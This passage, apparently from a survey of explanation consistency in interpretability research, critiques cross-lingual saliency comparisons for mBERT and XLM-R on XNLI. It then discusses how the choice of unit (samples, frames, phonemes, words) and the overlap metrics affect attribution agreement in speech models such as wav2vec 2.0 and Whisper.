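| The | 0.10 | Der | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| train | 0.50 | Zug | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| leaves | 0.40 | fährt, ab | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 |
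| at | 0.20 | um | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 8pm | 0.60 | 20, Uhr | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60 |

The sums are in the same order as the English scores, so the correlation is 1. Taking the higher of two linked scores instead of adding them would put "8pm" behind "train" and lower the correlation to 0.9.

Missing links can distort the correlation far more. If the aligner finds no match for "8pm", the formula as printed gives it a sum of zero, and the correlation drops from 1 to 0. Leaving "8pm" out of the comparison instead would keep the correlation at 1. A missing link for "The" would not change the correlation, because "The" is already in last place. The formula ignores German words without a link, however high their scores. Zaman and Belinkov do not report checking how unaligned words affect their results.

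### Signed and unsigned scores

The experiment used XNLI, a set of sentence pairs in 15 languages. The task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Zaman and Belinkov fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English pairs, training each model three times with different random seeds. They then compared English with Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

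Gradient-based explainers return one number per embedding dimension, and someone has to pool these into a single score per word. One option is to average them. The other is to take the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of squares, which is never negative. If the dimensions of a word contribute 4, −3 and −1, the average is 0 and the length is 5.1. These are the results for explanations of the predicted class:

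| Explainer | Average, or a single signed score | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Layer activation | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.23 | – |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | – |
| LIME | 0.04 | – |

Input×Gradient multiplies each embedding coordinate by its gradient. Occlusion blanks out one word at a time and records the change in output. Shapley sampling estimates the same quantities as SHAP. The plain-gradient row uses the results for guided backpropagation, which changes gradients only at a component called ReLU. Neither model contains a ReLU, so guided backpropagation returns ordinary gradients.

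Zaman and Belinkov conclude that gradient-based explainers are usually more faithful than those that perturb the input. I don't think their table supports this. Apart from layer activation, every explainer with signed attributions scores below 0.25 and every one with unsigned attributions scores above 0.55, and the table includes only signed versions of the perturbation methods. Among the signed versions, Shapley sampling, a perturbation method, scores higher than all three gradient methods. The effect of removing signs is clearest for the plain gradient, whose score rose from 0.00 to 0.57 when they averaged the absolute values of the gradients instead of the gradients themselves. Taking absolute values for occlusion too would have made the comparison fair.

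Taking the length scores higher here, but it is not clearly the better pooling method, either. Averaging preserves the total of the Integrated Gradients scores up to a constant factor, and taking the length does not. In the example above, the word's length is 5.1 even though the word had no net effect. Unsigned scores may do well mainly because they separate content words from words like "the" and "of", and translation preserves that distinction.

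Sampling noise is another likely cause of LIME's score of 0.04, and may account for much of the disagreement between languages. Zaman and Belinkov gave LIME only 50 altered copies of each text, and Burger and colleagues later criticised even 500 as too few.

### An explanation that ignores the prediction

Layer activation has the second-highest score in the table, 0.70, but it doesn't explain the prediction. It scores each word by its embedding from the model's first layer, before the model has compared the two sentences. The map is the same whether it is used to explain why the model predicted "contradiction" or why it didn't predict "implies". Replacing the weights in every later layer with random ones wouldn't change the score.

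A word and its translation probably have embeddings of similar length. *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2025) describes evidence that the input embeddings of translated tokens resemble each other. *SynWMD* (2022) cites earlier work in which the length of a word's embedding reflected the word's importance. An explainer that relies on embedding length can be highly consistent across translations without any information about the model's decision.

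This also casts doubt on Input×Gradient, the top-scoring method, because it contains the embedding as a factor. With length pooling, it scores 0.72, while the gradient alone scores 0.57 and the embedding alone 0.70. On mBERT, the gap between Input×Gradient and the embedding is less than 0.01. Most of Input×Gradient's apparent faithfulness could therefore come from the embedding, which does not depend on the prediction.

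Zaman and Belinkov rely on the principle that inconsistent explanations are unfaithful, but this doesn't imply that consistent explanations are faithful. They also argue that their measure distinguishes explainers better than erasure tests do, because its scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across methods, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the erasure tests. But a measure's scores can differ between explainers for reasons other than faithfulness, such as whether an explainer gives both positive and negative scores.

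Layer activation did worse in their other tests. When they kept only the words it ranked highest, the model's confidence fell more than with any other explainer, though the differences were small. Layer activation also agreed poorly with the words people had highlighted as reasons, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.65 for the gradient.

A sensitivity score, as in COSE, would expose the problem. XNLI is convenient for this because each premise comes with three hypotheses, one for each label. When the hypothesis and label change, the map over the premise should usually change too, but the layer-activation map would not. It would also help to report the consistency of a few explainers that ignore the model, such as one that scores each word by its rarity, because another explainer's consistency score means little unless it is higher than theirs.

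### Whether the model treats both languages alike

The method attributes any disagreement to the explainer, which is valid only if the model used corresponding words in both languages. For some pairs, the model can't have reached its decision in the same way, because its decisions differ between the languages. mBERT was right on 81.5% of the English pairs and 71.2% of the German ones, so its predictions must have differed on at least 10% of them. The formula still includes these pairs, even though an explanation of the predicted class concerns one class in English and another in German.

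Zaman and Belinkov also computed explanations of the loss, which measures the model's error against the correct label and so refers to the same class in every language. This raised the signed scores of Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley sampling by about 0.05 each. Keeping only translation pairs with matching predictions might raise them further.

To check that translations are similar inputs, Zaman and Belinkov compared the models' final internal representations of eight sentence pairs with those of their translations. They tested whether the true translations were more similar to the originals than ten random batches were. Multilingual models passed more often than monolingual ones. The result is reassuring, but the test is undemanding, because a model can form similar final representations of two sentences while relying on different words in each.

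They also added the three languages on which the models did worst, and found that consistency rose with task accuracy (r = 0.83, p = 0.02). In the table, consistency is the average over all explainers. The last row, from their per-language results, is layer activation with length pooling, averaged over the two models:

| | Bulgarian | German | Spanish | French | Thai | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
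| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Consistency | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Layer activation | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Explanations can be less consistent in a language the model understands poorly even if the model doesn't reason differently in it. Layer activation contains no information about the model's reasoning, yet its consistency also correlates with accuracy, at about 0.72. Its collapse on Thai must come from the embeddings, the division into tokens or the aligner. The last two are likely causes because Thai is written without spaces between words. XLM-R was also 17 points more accurate than mBERT on Thai, yet its Input×Gradient explanations were no more consistent (0.27, against 0.29 for mBERT).

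It is unclear how much tokenization matters in general. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that explanations of larger multilingual models were less faithful relative to those of monolingual models, and suggested the tokenizers as a possible cause. Basu and Chakraborty found no simple relationship between tokenization and faithfulness. GPT-2 splits Hindi far more finely than French, but its gradient explanations beat random words 66% of the time in Hindi and 15.8% in French. Comparisons between languages also depend on the texts. GPT-2's score for German was 52.4% on texts originally written in German and 34.1% on texts translated from English.

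Better evidence from newer models links a wrong answer in one language to a different internal process. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) took 148 reading questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but not in Italian. They copied the model's internal state at one middle layer from the English run into the Italian run, which corrected 68.9% of the answers. For 41.2% of the questions, the state from the matching English question corrected the answer, but the state from an unrelated question with the same answer letter did not. If the Italian run had already been in an equivalent state, copying would have changed little. When a model answers only one of two translations correctly, its explanations for them ought to differ, so consistency scores should exclude such pairs or be reported separately for them.

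Keeping only pairs with correct answers would not guarantee identical processing either. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared how Gemma-3-27B represents different versions of 300 sentences, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into features that are meant to be interpretable. The sets of features active at the last token had an average Jaccard index of 0.63 for English paraphrases and 0.50 for Serbian and Russian translations. The index was 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The active features evidently reflect shared meaning, but even an English paraphrase changes a good part of them.

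### What depends on the aligner

Zaman and Belinkov tested the aligner by replacing its links with random ones, and the correlations fell to nearly zero. This confirms that the links matter, but a mediocre aligner would pass the same test.

The Ecosyste.ms project page for *Cross-Align*, a rival aligner, lists awesome-align's error rate as 15.6% on German–English and 4.4% on English–French. Average consistency was nearly the same for German and French, at 0.38 and 0.40, so errors of this size may not matter much. The page gives no figures for Thai, Swahili or Urdu.

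Word alignment is sometimes ambiguous, so *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) warns against using it as a benchmark for saliency methods. The sum in the formula also distorts the result when one foreign word covers several English ones. For example, if the German word "Fensterplatz" ("window seat") scores 0.6 and the aligner links it to both English words, each receives the full 0.6 and the total doubles.

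Researchers could use Serbian to find out how much of the inconsistency comes from the aligner. Serbian is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one to the other without loss. The words stay in the same order, so they can be matched by position without an aligner. Karne found a feature overlap of 0.73 between the two versions, higher than for paraphrases or translations. Running Zaman and Belinkov's test on these pairs would give a score free of alignment errors, though the model would still split the two versions into different tokens.

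Another option is to keep the input fixed and change only the language of the explanation. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for a label, words quoted from the input as evidence, and a written explanation. The input was in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali, and the prompt requested the explanation either in that language or in English. Accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point, but the quoted words did change. On Bengali sentence pairs, the overlap between Qwen's quoted words and human highlights was 0.375 when the explanation was in Bengali and 0.507 when it was in English.

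This looks like an inconsistency that translation cannot explain, because the input is identical and task accuracy is nearly the same. However, Banerjee and colleagues compare each set of quoted words only with human highlights. Computing the overlap between the two sets would measure consistency directly. Any test with machine-translated inputs also needs a check that translation preserved the correct label. Here, two bilingual annotators checked 50 translations per language, and the researchers excluded those for which either annotator thought the label had changed.

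*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) compares whole sentences, so it doesn't need links between words. It uses a multilingual sentence encoder to measure how similar counterfactual edits are across languages, and measures their similarity again after translating them back into English. This method suits explanations that are themselves sentences, but it can't compare the scores of individual words.

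### Aligning paraphrases

The four steps don't require two languages, so they could also be applied to paraphrases. The Explanation Stability Score for paraphrases appears to compare words by position, and an aligner would let it compare corresponding words instead. Matching words should often be easier between paraphrases than between translations, because many words appear in both versions.

For "The film was tedious" and "I found the film a bit of a bore", an aligner might link "tedious" to the last five words. Suppose "tedious" scores 0.9 and "film" 0.1 in the first version, while in the second, "film" scores 0.1, "bit" 0.1, "bore" 0.5 and "found" 0.3. The words linked to "tedious" sum to 0.6, which is still more than "film", so the two maps agree in rank. But "found" is not linked to any word in the first version, so the comparison omits 30% of the second explanation. A paraphrase metric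 should report the unmatched share for both texts alongside the correlation.

Soft alignment avoids the choice between linking "tedious" to the whole phrase and linking it only to "bore", by letting a word match several others to different degrees. One way to compute it is optimal transport, the same mathematics as the Wasserstein distance between heatmaps. *Rationalizing Text Matching* (2020) uses it to align two texts. Each word in the first text has a weight $a_i$, each word in the second a weight $b_j$, and moving weight between them costs $C_{ij}$, which is low for words with similar meanings. The alignment is the cheapest plan $P$ that moves everything:

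$$\min_{P\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\;\; \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j$$

No published metric appears to use such a plan to compare the saliency maps of two texts, but it would be simple to do. Each word in the second text could divide its score among its partners in proportion to $P_{ij}$:

$$\bar\omega_i=\sum_j\frac{P_{ij}}{b_j}\,\omega_j$$

This keeps the total constant, so "Fensterplatz" would give 0.3 each to "window" and "seat" if the plan divided it equally.

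The matching depends on how the words are weighted. If all words in a text weigh the same, each of the four words in "The film was tedious" carries a quarter of the weight, and each of the nine in the paraphrase carries a ninth. "Tedious" can then take the weight of only 2.25 words, so the rest of "a bit of a bore" has to be matched with other words. *MoverScore* (2019), which compares generated text with a reference, gives rarer words more weight, which would leave more room for "bore". The constraints also force "found" to match something, even if nothing fits. Partial transport allows some of the weight to stay unmatched.

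Matching words by the smallest total distance can also produce wrong pairs. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) gives an example in which this method pairs "Obama" with "president" and "media" with "press", although the structure of the two sentences implies different pairs. Adding information about sentence structure from BERT's attention weights corrected the alignment in that example.

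One could skip the separate alignment and use the saliency scores as the weights. The best plan would then minimize the total of weight moved times the distance between words, and that minimum would be the saliency distance. Suppose the distance from "tedious" to "bore" is 0.3 and the distance between any other two different words is 1. If the first map puts 0.2 on "film" and 0.8 on "tedious", and the second puts 0.2 on "film" and 0.8 on "bore", the saliency distance is 0.24. If the second map instead puts 0.9 on "film" and 0.1 on "bore", the saliency distance is 0.73.

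The ordering is right, but the distance between the first pair of maps isn't zero even though they agree perfectly, because it includes the difference between the words. Synonymity weighting has the same flaw. Negative scores are also a problem, because weights can't be negative, and dropping the signs would treat a word that supports the prediction like one that opposes it. And because the plan depends on the scores, it can pair words that don't correspond if doing so minimizes the distance between the maps. Zaman and Belinkov prevent this by fixing the alignment before looking at the scores.

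## Choosing the unit of explanation in speech models

Unlike a paraphrase or a translation, a recording does not come divided into words, so anyone explaining a speech model has to decide whether to score single samples, short frames, phonemes (individual speech sounds, such as the /s/ in "sun") or whole words. This choice greatly affects how consistent the explanations look.

### What a speech model receives

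A recording usually reaches the model as a waveform, a list of 16,000 air-pressure readings per second. *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) describes a model that takes this list directly. Its first layers, a small convolutional network, turn the list into learned frames, one about every 20 milliseconds (ms). Each frame summarizes 25 ms of sound in 512 numbers.

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper takes a spectrogram instead, a grid of the sound's energy in each frequency band at each moment. According to *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026), each column of the grid covers 25 ms, a new column starts every 10 ms, and there are 80 bands. The bands are narrower at low frequencies, where human hearing is more precise. Whisper always processes 30 seconds of sound and pads shorter recordings with zeros.

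These are the numbers of scores an explainer returns for a three-second recording, depending on the unit:

| Unit | Scores |
|---|---|
| Waveform samples | 48,000 |
| Cells of Whisper's spectrogram, without the padding | 24,000 |
| Single numbers in wav2vec 2.0's frames | 76,288 |
| Whole wav2vec 2.0 frames | 149 |
| Phonemes of about 80 ms | about 38 |
| Words | perhaps 8 |

A classifier needs one spectrogram map per recording. A recogniser produces its transcript token by token, and SPES, the explainer used in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025), returns a separate map for each token. A three-second recording with ten tokens would have 240,000 scores. SPES perturbs groups of cells with similar energy rather than one cell at a time, and *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) keeps only the top 3% of the scores.

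Newer models use longer frames. The audio encoder of *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) produces 25 frames per second, and Qwen3-Omni's produces 12.5, according to *OmniCodec* (2026). At 12.5 frames per second, each frame covers 80 ms, about the length of a phoneme, which keeps the explanation map short. But the encoder's attention layers have already mixed information from other moments into each frame, so a high score for a frame doesn't prove that the sound at that moment mattered.

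### Nine copies of one model

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested how much the unit matters. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 nine times on each of three tasks, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Two tasks, identifying a speaker's gender and identifying the speaker among 40 people, used 12,040 recordings from the Common Voice collection. The third was intent classification, or identifying the action, object and location in a spoken command to a smart home. Accuracy was between 99.0 and 99.9%.

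Shen and colleagues used four explainers: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and feature ablation, a form of occlusion that silences one piece of the input at a time. Each explainer scored three types of input: the waveform, a spectrogram and the learned frames. wav2vec 2.0 doesn't accept spectrograms, so they added a step before it that converts a spectrogram back into a waveform. On the waveform, LIME and feature ablation silenced pieces of 10 ms, because shorter pieces would have taken too much computation.

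To compare two models $i$ and $j$, they took the top-scoring 20% of units in each map and measured the overlap. If $T_i(n)$ is the set of top units that model $i$'s explanation gives for recording $n$, the inter-seed agreement (ISA) over $N$ recordings is

$$\mathrm{ISA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|T_i(n)\cap T_j(n)|}{|T_i(n)|}$$

Shen and colleagues report the median over all 36 pairs of the nine models. As a baseline, they shuffled the scores within each map. Two random selections of a fifth of the units share about a fifth of their members, so the baseline is about 0.2 for a long map.

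Agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations of task, explainer and input. The exception was Integrated Gradients on the learned frames in the gender task, with a median of about 0.7 and a wide spread. LIME was barely above the baseline in most cases. The choice of explainer generally affected agreement more than the type of input did, and Integrated Gradients usually had the highest agreement.

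Part of that lead may come from the recording rather than the models. The multiplier in Integrated Gradients, here the difference between the recording and silence, is the same for all nine models because Shen and colleagues froze the layers that produce the frames. Suppose half the samples in a recording are silent, so they score zero, and the rest receive random positive and negative scores. The top 20% of each map then falls entirely within the louder half and covers 40% of it. Two unrelated maps would overlap by 0.4, twice the shuffled baseline, only because neither selects silent samples. Shuffling scores only within the louder half would give a fairer baseline.

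The overlap can also be low when two explanations are nearly identical. If a speaker's voice is equally recognisable throughout a recording, a faithful map is almost flat, and tiny differences determine which frames enter the top 20%. Two flat maps with small, independent variations would overlap by about 0.2. Reporting the top units' share of the total absolute score helps detect this. If the top 20% of frames account for only 22% of the total, it hardly matters which frames they are.

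### Averaging over words and silencing words

Shen and colleagues found that two ways of grouping the scores did little to fix noisy maps. They summed the scores over 20 ms frames, and then averaged them over whole words, using a forced aligner (software that finds the start and end of each word from the transcript). Even for intent, where one would expect the models to rely on particular words, agreement on the learned frames never exceeded 0.6.

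They then had LIME and feature ablation silence whole words, and agreement on intent rose sharply. Agreement rose less for location than for action and object, perhaps because several words in a command can indicate the location. The type of input also mattered less than before. For gender and speaker, no combination of explainer and input was consistently reliable.

Shen and colleagues suggest that silencing a single tiny piece of audio has a small, noisy effect because neighbouring pieces carry nearly the same information. Silencing a word that determines the intent has a large effect in every model, which leaves little room for disagreement between them.

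Averaging the scores afterwards cannot fix this. The word "lights", for example, might last 400 ms, or forty 10 ms pieces. If the model can recognise the word with any one piece missing, silencing each piece in turn changes nothing, so all forty scores are zero. Their average is also zero, even though silencing the whole word would change the prediction.

This argument applies to feature ablation but not to Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the full change in output, so their word totals should include the effect of "lights". However, Shen and colleagues averaged the scores within each word, which can reverse the ranking that totals would give. For example, a word with a total of 0.6 over 60 frames averages 0.01, while one with a total of 0.2 over ten frames averages 0.02 and ranks higher. Comparing word totals would show whether this is why Integrated Gradients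 did not improve.

LIME may instead have improved because it had fewer weights to estimate. Three seconds of audio contain 300 pieces of 10 ms, so LIME has to estimate 300 weights from randomly altered copies, whereas a five-word command needs only five. Some of its disagreement between seeds is therefore probably sampling noise. Feature ablation involves no sampling, so its improvement is better evidence that the size of the silenced piece matters.

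Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Speech Models*, had recommended the opposite order, scoring the smallest available units first and grouping them afterwards. They argue that a model processes short frames, not words, and that nobody knows whether a recogniser relies on stretches shorter or longer than a word. Scoring whole words from the start could impose a human division of speech on the model.

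The objection is sound, but it concerns faithfulness, while Shen and colleagues measured agreement. Silencing "lights" gives a repeatable answer about whether the word matters, but it can't show whether the model needed only the /l/ or used a rise in pitch across three words. Averaging scores that change with every seed doesn't show this either. A better approach is to silence pieces of several lengths and report agreement for each. *Explainable AI for Speech Data* (Gatto, 2025) describes software that could do this, since it silences single phonemes or groups of neighbouring ones. Gatto applied it to the same collection of spoken commands.

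### Whether different seeds use the same evidence

Shen and colleagues compare explanations of the same recording under different models, $E(f_i,x)$ and $E(f_j,x)$, whereas a consistency metric compares explanations of a recording and a changed version of it under the same model, $E(f,x)$ and $E(f,\tilde x)$. An explainer's outputs could differ between seeds and still be very similar for two similar recordings under any one model.

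Shen and colleagues' test also penalises an explainer when its explanations differ across the nine models, which is fair only if all nine use the same evidence. They assume this because the models start from the same pre-trained network, are highly accurate and nearly always predict the same label. The shared starting point makes the assumption more plausible, but matching labels are weak support because two models can recognise the same speaker from different vowels.

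The mistakes are slightly more informative. On recordings that at least one model got wrong, agreement between the models had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.36 for gender and between 0.52 and 0.68 for the other tasks (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). This suggests that the models differ somewhat, although each made only two or three gender mistakes, given 99.9% accuracy on about 2,400 test recordings.

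Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, examined text tasks in which the evidence is known. They fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa with different seeds to classify ten-word sentences, then kept 100 equally accurate ones. In one task, every sentence in one class contained "John" and every sentence in the other contained "James". The correlation between each model's explanation and the average explanation of the other models was close to 1. Only the name scored high in the explanations.

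In another version, random words replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The correlation for that class fell to about 0.7, although the models still classified every sentence correctly. The explainer can only score words that are present, and no word in these sentences identified the class.

Any two models agree less than that 0.7 implies, because averaging the other 99 explanations removes most of their individual noise. If every pair of maps has correlation $r$, the correlation of one map with the average of many is about $\sqrt{r}$, so 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between two models.

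On real texts, explanations agreed more when models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than when they distinguished news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues attribute this to the different vocabularies of the two sciences. Speech seems to follow the same pattern, with more agreement on intent, which depends on particular words, than on speaker identity, cues to which run throughout the recording. Low agreement on speaker identity may therefore mean that the models relied on different cues among many equally good ones, and a faithful explainer should show that difference.

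A recording with planted evidence would help separate the two causes. Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, added a short burst of noise at a random moment to speech recordings and trained a classifier to detect it. In their example, the explanation marks the burst. If someone trained nine such classifiers, the explanations should all mark the burst, and if they didn't, the explainer would be at fault.

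High agreement also needs checking, since an explainer that always returns the same map would score a perfect 1. Real explainers can have milder biases of this kind. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that explainers of text models favour certain words and positions, and that some of these biases recur across seeds. To detect such a bias in speech, one could compare the maps of two different recordings, each under a different seed, matching them by relative position. Agreement between seeds on the same recording counts as evidence only if it is clearly higher than agreement between different recordings.

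*Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) defines a consistency metric that also holds the recording fixed and changes the model. It compares explanations across different speech recognisers, which are even less likely to use the same evidence than copies of one network are.

### Phonemes as units

Phonemes are short enough to show which part of a word mattered, and there are few enough of them to silence one at a time. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) used phonemes to explain a phoneme recogniser built with the Kaldi toolkit. Their recordings came from TIMIT, a collection in which linguists marked where each phoneme starts and ends. All 630 speakers read the same sentence.

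LIME needs a single output to explain, so Wu and colleagues took one phoneme of the transcript at a time and recorded whether it survived when they silenced random segments of the recording. They tried three versions:

- Plain LIME silences marked segments anywhere in the recording.
- LIME-WS silences marked segments only within a short window, which slides along the recording from one altered copy to the next.
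- LIME-TS uses the same sliding window but divides the recording into equal pieces of 70 ms, so it doesn't need hand-marked segments.

The table shows how often the segment in which the speaker actually said the phoneme was among the highest-ranked ones:

| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LIME | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LIME-WS | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| LIME-TS | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
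| Random order, marked segments | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Random order, 70 ms pieces | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The window clearly helped, since plain LIME and LIME-WS use the same segments and scoring. Wu and colleagues explain that distant sounds rarely affect a phoneme, so silencing them gives LIME little information.

The larger jump to LIME-TS is harder to interpret. Nearly 40% of the marked phonemes overlap more than one 70 ms piece, and finding any of these pieces counts as a success. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes high scores easier to reach. The random baseline barely rises, but this doesn't rule out a larger effect on LIME-TS, because a method that usually selects a place next to the right one gains far more from lenient scoring than random guessing does. Counting only the piece with the largest overlap would be stricter.

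The score measures location rather than consistency, and it assumes that a phoneme's own segment is the most important one. That is usually reasonable, but a recogniser can also identify a phoneme from its neighbours. A correct explanation would then highlight the neighbours and be scored as wrong.

Equal pieces of time have another disadvantage for a consistency metric. If a recording starts 35 ms later, each 70 ms piece contains half of its previous sound and half of its neighbour's. Scores can then change even if the model and the explainer respond perfectly to the shift. The effect can be worse with the one-second units that *OmniTrace* (2026) uses to explain models that accept text, images, audio and video, because a small shift can move a whole word into the next unit. Phoneme and word boundaries, by contrast, move with the speech.

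### Grouping a finished map by phoneme

Gupta and colleagues use phonemes only after explaining a spectrogram in the ordinary way. They pool the scores within each phoneme, keep the phonemes with the highest pooled scores, and mark every frequency band for the whole duration of each. The resulting mask consists of complete vertical strips instead of scattered cells.

They tested this on classifiers that distinguish a real speaker from synthetic copies of the same voice, made with the speech generators Tacotron2 and FastSpeech2. Their measure of faithfulness was how far the classifier's confidence drops when the marked parts are removed:

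| Parts removed | Tacotron2 | FastSpeech2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Integrated Gradients map | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Top phonemes by Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Random phonemes | 0.037 | 0.27 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that grouping by phoneme makes explanations much more faithful. For FastSpeech2, however, most of the improvement comes from removing whole strips of sound, since removing random phonemes already produces a drop of 0.27 and the choice of phonemes adds only 0.08. For Tacotron2, phonemes chosen by the plain gradient did worse than random ones (0.015).

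The results also depend on how the scores are pooled. Averages worked better for Tacotron2 and sums for FastSpeech2, and taking absolute values helped only for FastSpeech2. Gupta and colleagues chose these settings because they gave more faithful masks. A consistency metric would have to use the same settings for both recordings and fix them in advance. Comparing the pooled scores would also be better than comparing the final masks. If the tenth- and eleventh-ranked phonemes score 0.101 and 0.100, a tiny change can swap them, and a mask that keeps ten phonemes then loses one whole strip and gains another.

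Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, applied a similar method to a newer detector based on WavLM, a speech model trained on unlabelled recordings. They averaged Grad-CAM scores over each phoneme and each pause in a test set of 680,774 recordings. Pauses and other non-speech received 7 to 25% of the total score, depending on how the fake speech was produced. Shen and colleagues discard everything between words when they average, which is harmless for commands but could remove up to a quarter of the explanation here. A metric for fake-voice detection should treat pauses as units too.

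Taylor and colleagues also found that the peaks supporting a "real" verdict tended to lie near the edges of phonemes, while those supporting "fake" lay further inside. Averaging over a phoneme hides this difference, because two maps could have the same phoneme scores even if one highlights the transition between sounds and the other highlights the middle of a vowel.

Errors in automatic boundaries carry over into every method that relies on them. The recogniser that Gupta and colleagues used to find phonemes has an error rate of 24.6%, and Taylor and colleagues warn that alignment may be worse for degraded or strongly synthetic speech. In *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026) build groups of phonemes into the detector, so that each decision comes with a breakdown by type of sound. This removes the need to group a finished map, but similar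 recordings could still receive different breakdowns.

### From changed models to changed recordings

The overlap measure of Shen and colleagues needs only a small alteration to become a consistency metric. Keep one model $f$, make an altered recording $\tilde x$ with the same predicted label, and compare the top units of the two maps. If $T$ selects the top units and $a$ matches the units of the altered recording to those of the original, the score is

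$$\frac{|T(E(f,x))\cap a(T(E(f,\tilde x)))|}{|T(E(f,x))|}$$

With words as units, the third word of one version corresponds to the third word of the other, even if the speech is faster. When software has changed the speed, the new word boundaries can be calculated from the original ones without running the forced aligner again. If the recording is sped up by a factor of 1.25, a boundary at 1.00 seconds moves to 0.80 seconds. If the aligner were run separately on both versions, its errors could be mistaken for changes in the explanation.

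Suppose feature ablation gives these scores for a command before and after someone adds faint noise:

| | turn | the | kitchen | lights | on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| With noise | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The top 20% of the five words is just "kitchen" in both versions, so the overlap is 1. The top 40% is "kitchen" and "lights" in the original but "kitchen" and "on" in the noisy version, so the overlap is 0.5, barely above the average of 0.4 expected from random scores. Evaluations on short commands should therefore report several cut-offs with their chance levels, or compare the scores directly.

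Running this test on all nine models would also help interpret the disagreement between seeds. If each model's explanations overlap by 0.9 across noisy copies of a recording but by only 0.5 across seeds, sampling noise can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The models may use different evidence, or the explainer may be too sensitive to small differences in their weights. If two LIME runs on the same recording and model overlap by only 0.3, LIME's own randomness is enough to explain its low agreement between seeds.

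No one seems to have repeated the nine-seed experiment on a larger speech model. The nearest newer work, *Listening with Attention* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), changes the recording instead. It measures how similar explanations remain after mild noise or a shift in time, for Whisper-large-v3 (1.55 billion parameters) and Canary-Qwen-2.5B. On Whisper, LIME scored 0.60, SHAP 0.62, Integrated Gradients 0.63 and raw attention 0.66. The paper's own explainer, LEAF-X, scored 0.78 by combining attention from all layers and giving more weight to attention heads that focus on a few frames.

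LIME still ranks last, but only 0.03 behind Integrated Gradients, and Ranjan and colleagues estimate that scores vary by 0.01 to 0.03 between runs. These scores are not directly comparable with inter-seed agreement, or even with ordinary correlations, because the researchers rescaled them. The printed formula also compares the two maps without undoing the time shift in the second, so it penalizes an explainer whose map moves with the speech.

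Anyone applying the overlap measure to Whisper should also remove the padding first. A three-second recording fills only a tenth of the 30-second input, so the top 20% of cells is twice the number the recording occupies. If the padding scores zero and every speech cell scores above zero, the top 20% of any map includes all the speech cells. Any two maps then overlap by at least 0.5, even if they rank the speech cells in opposite orders.

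## Which changes to a recording preserve its meaning

To measure consistency, an experimenter has to change a recording without changing the evidence that the model should use. Raising the pitch of a spoken command leaves its words intact, so a smart-home model's response and the explanation for it should stay the same. The same shift changes the evidence for a model that identifies the speaker's gender, so whether two recordings are semantically adjacent depends on the task.

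The table gives rough judgements of what moderate versions of seven changes do to the evidence for four tasks:

| Change | Words of a command | Emotion | Speaker or gender | Real or fake voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | Same | Same | Same | May hide traces of synthesis |
| Volume | Same | Loudness can signal anger | Same | Same |
| Time shift | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Tempo | Same | Often changes | Slight change | Software adds its own traces |
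| Pitch | Same | Often changes | Changes | Software adds its own traces |
| Another speaker | Same | Same only if the tone matches | Changes | Same if both voices are real |
| File compression | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | May remove traces of synthesis |

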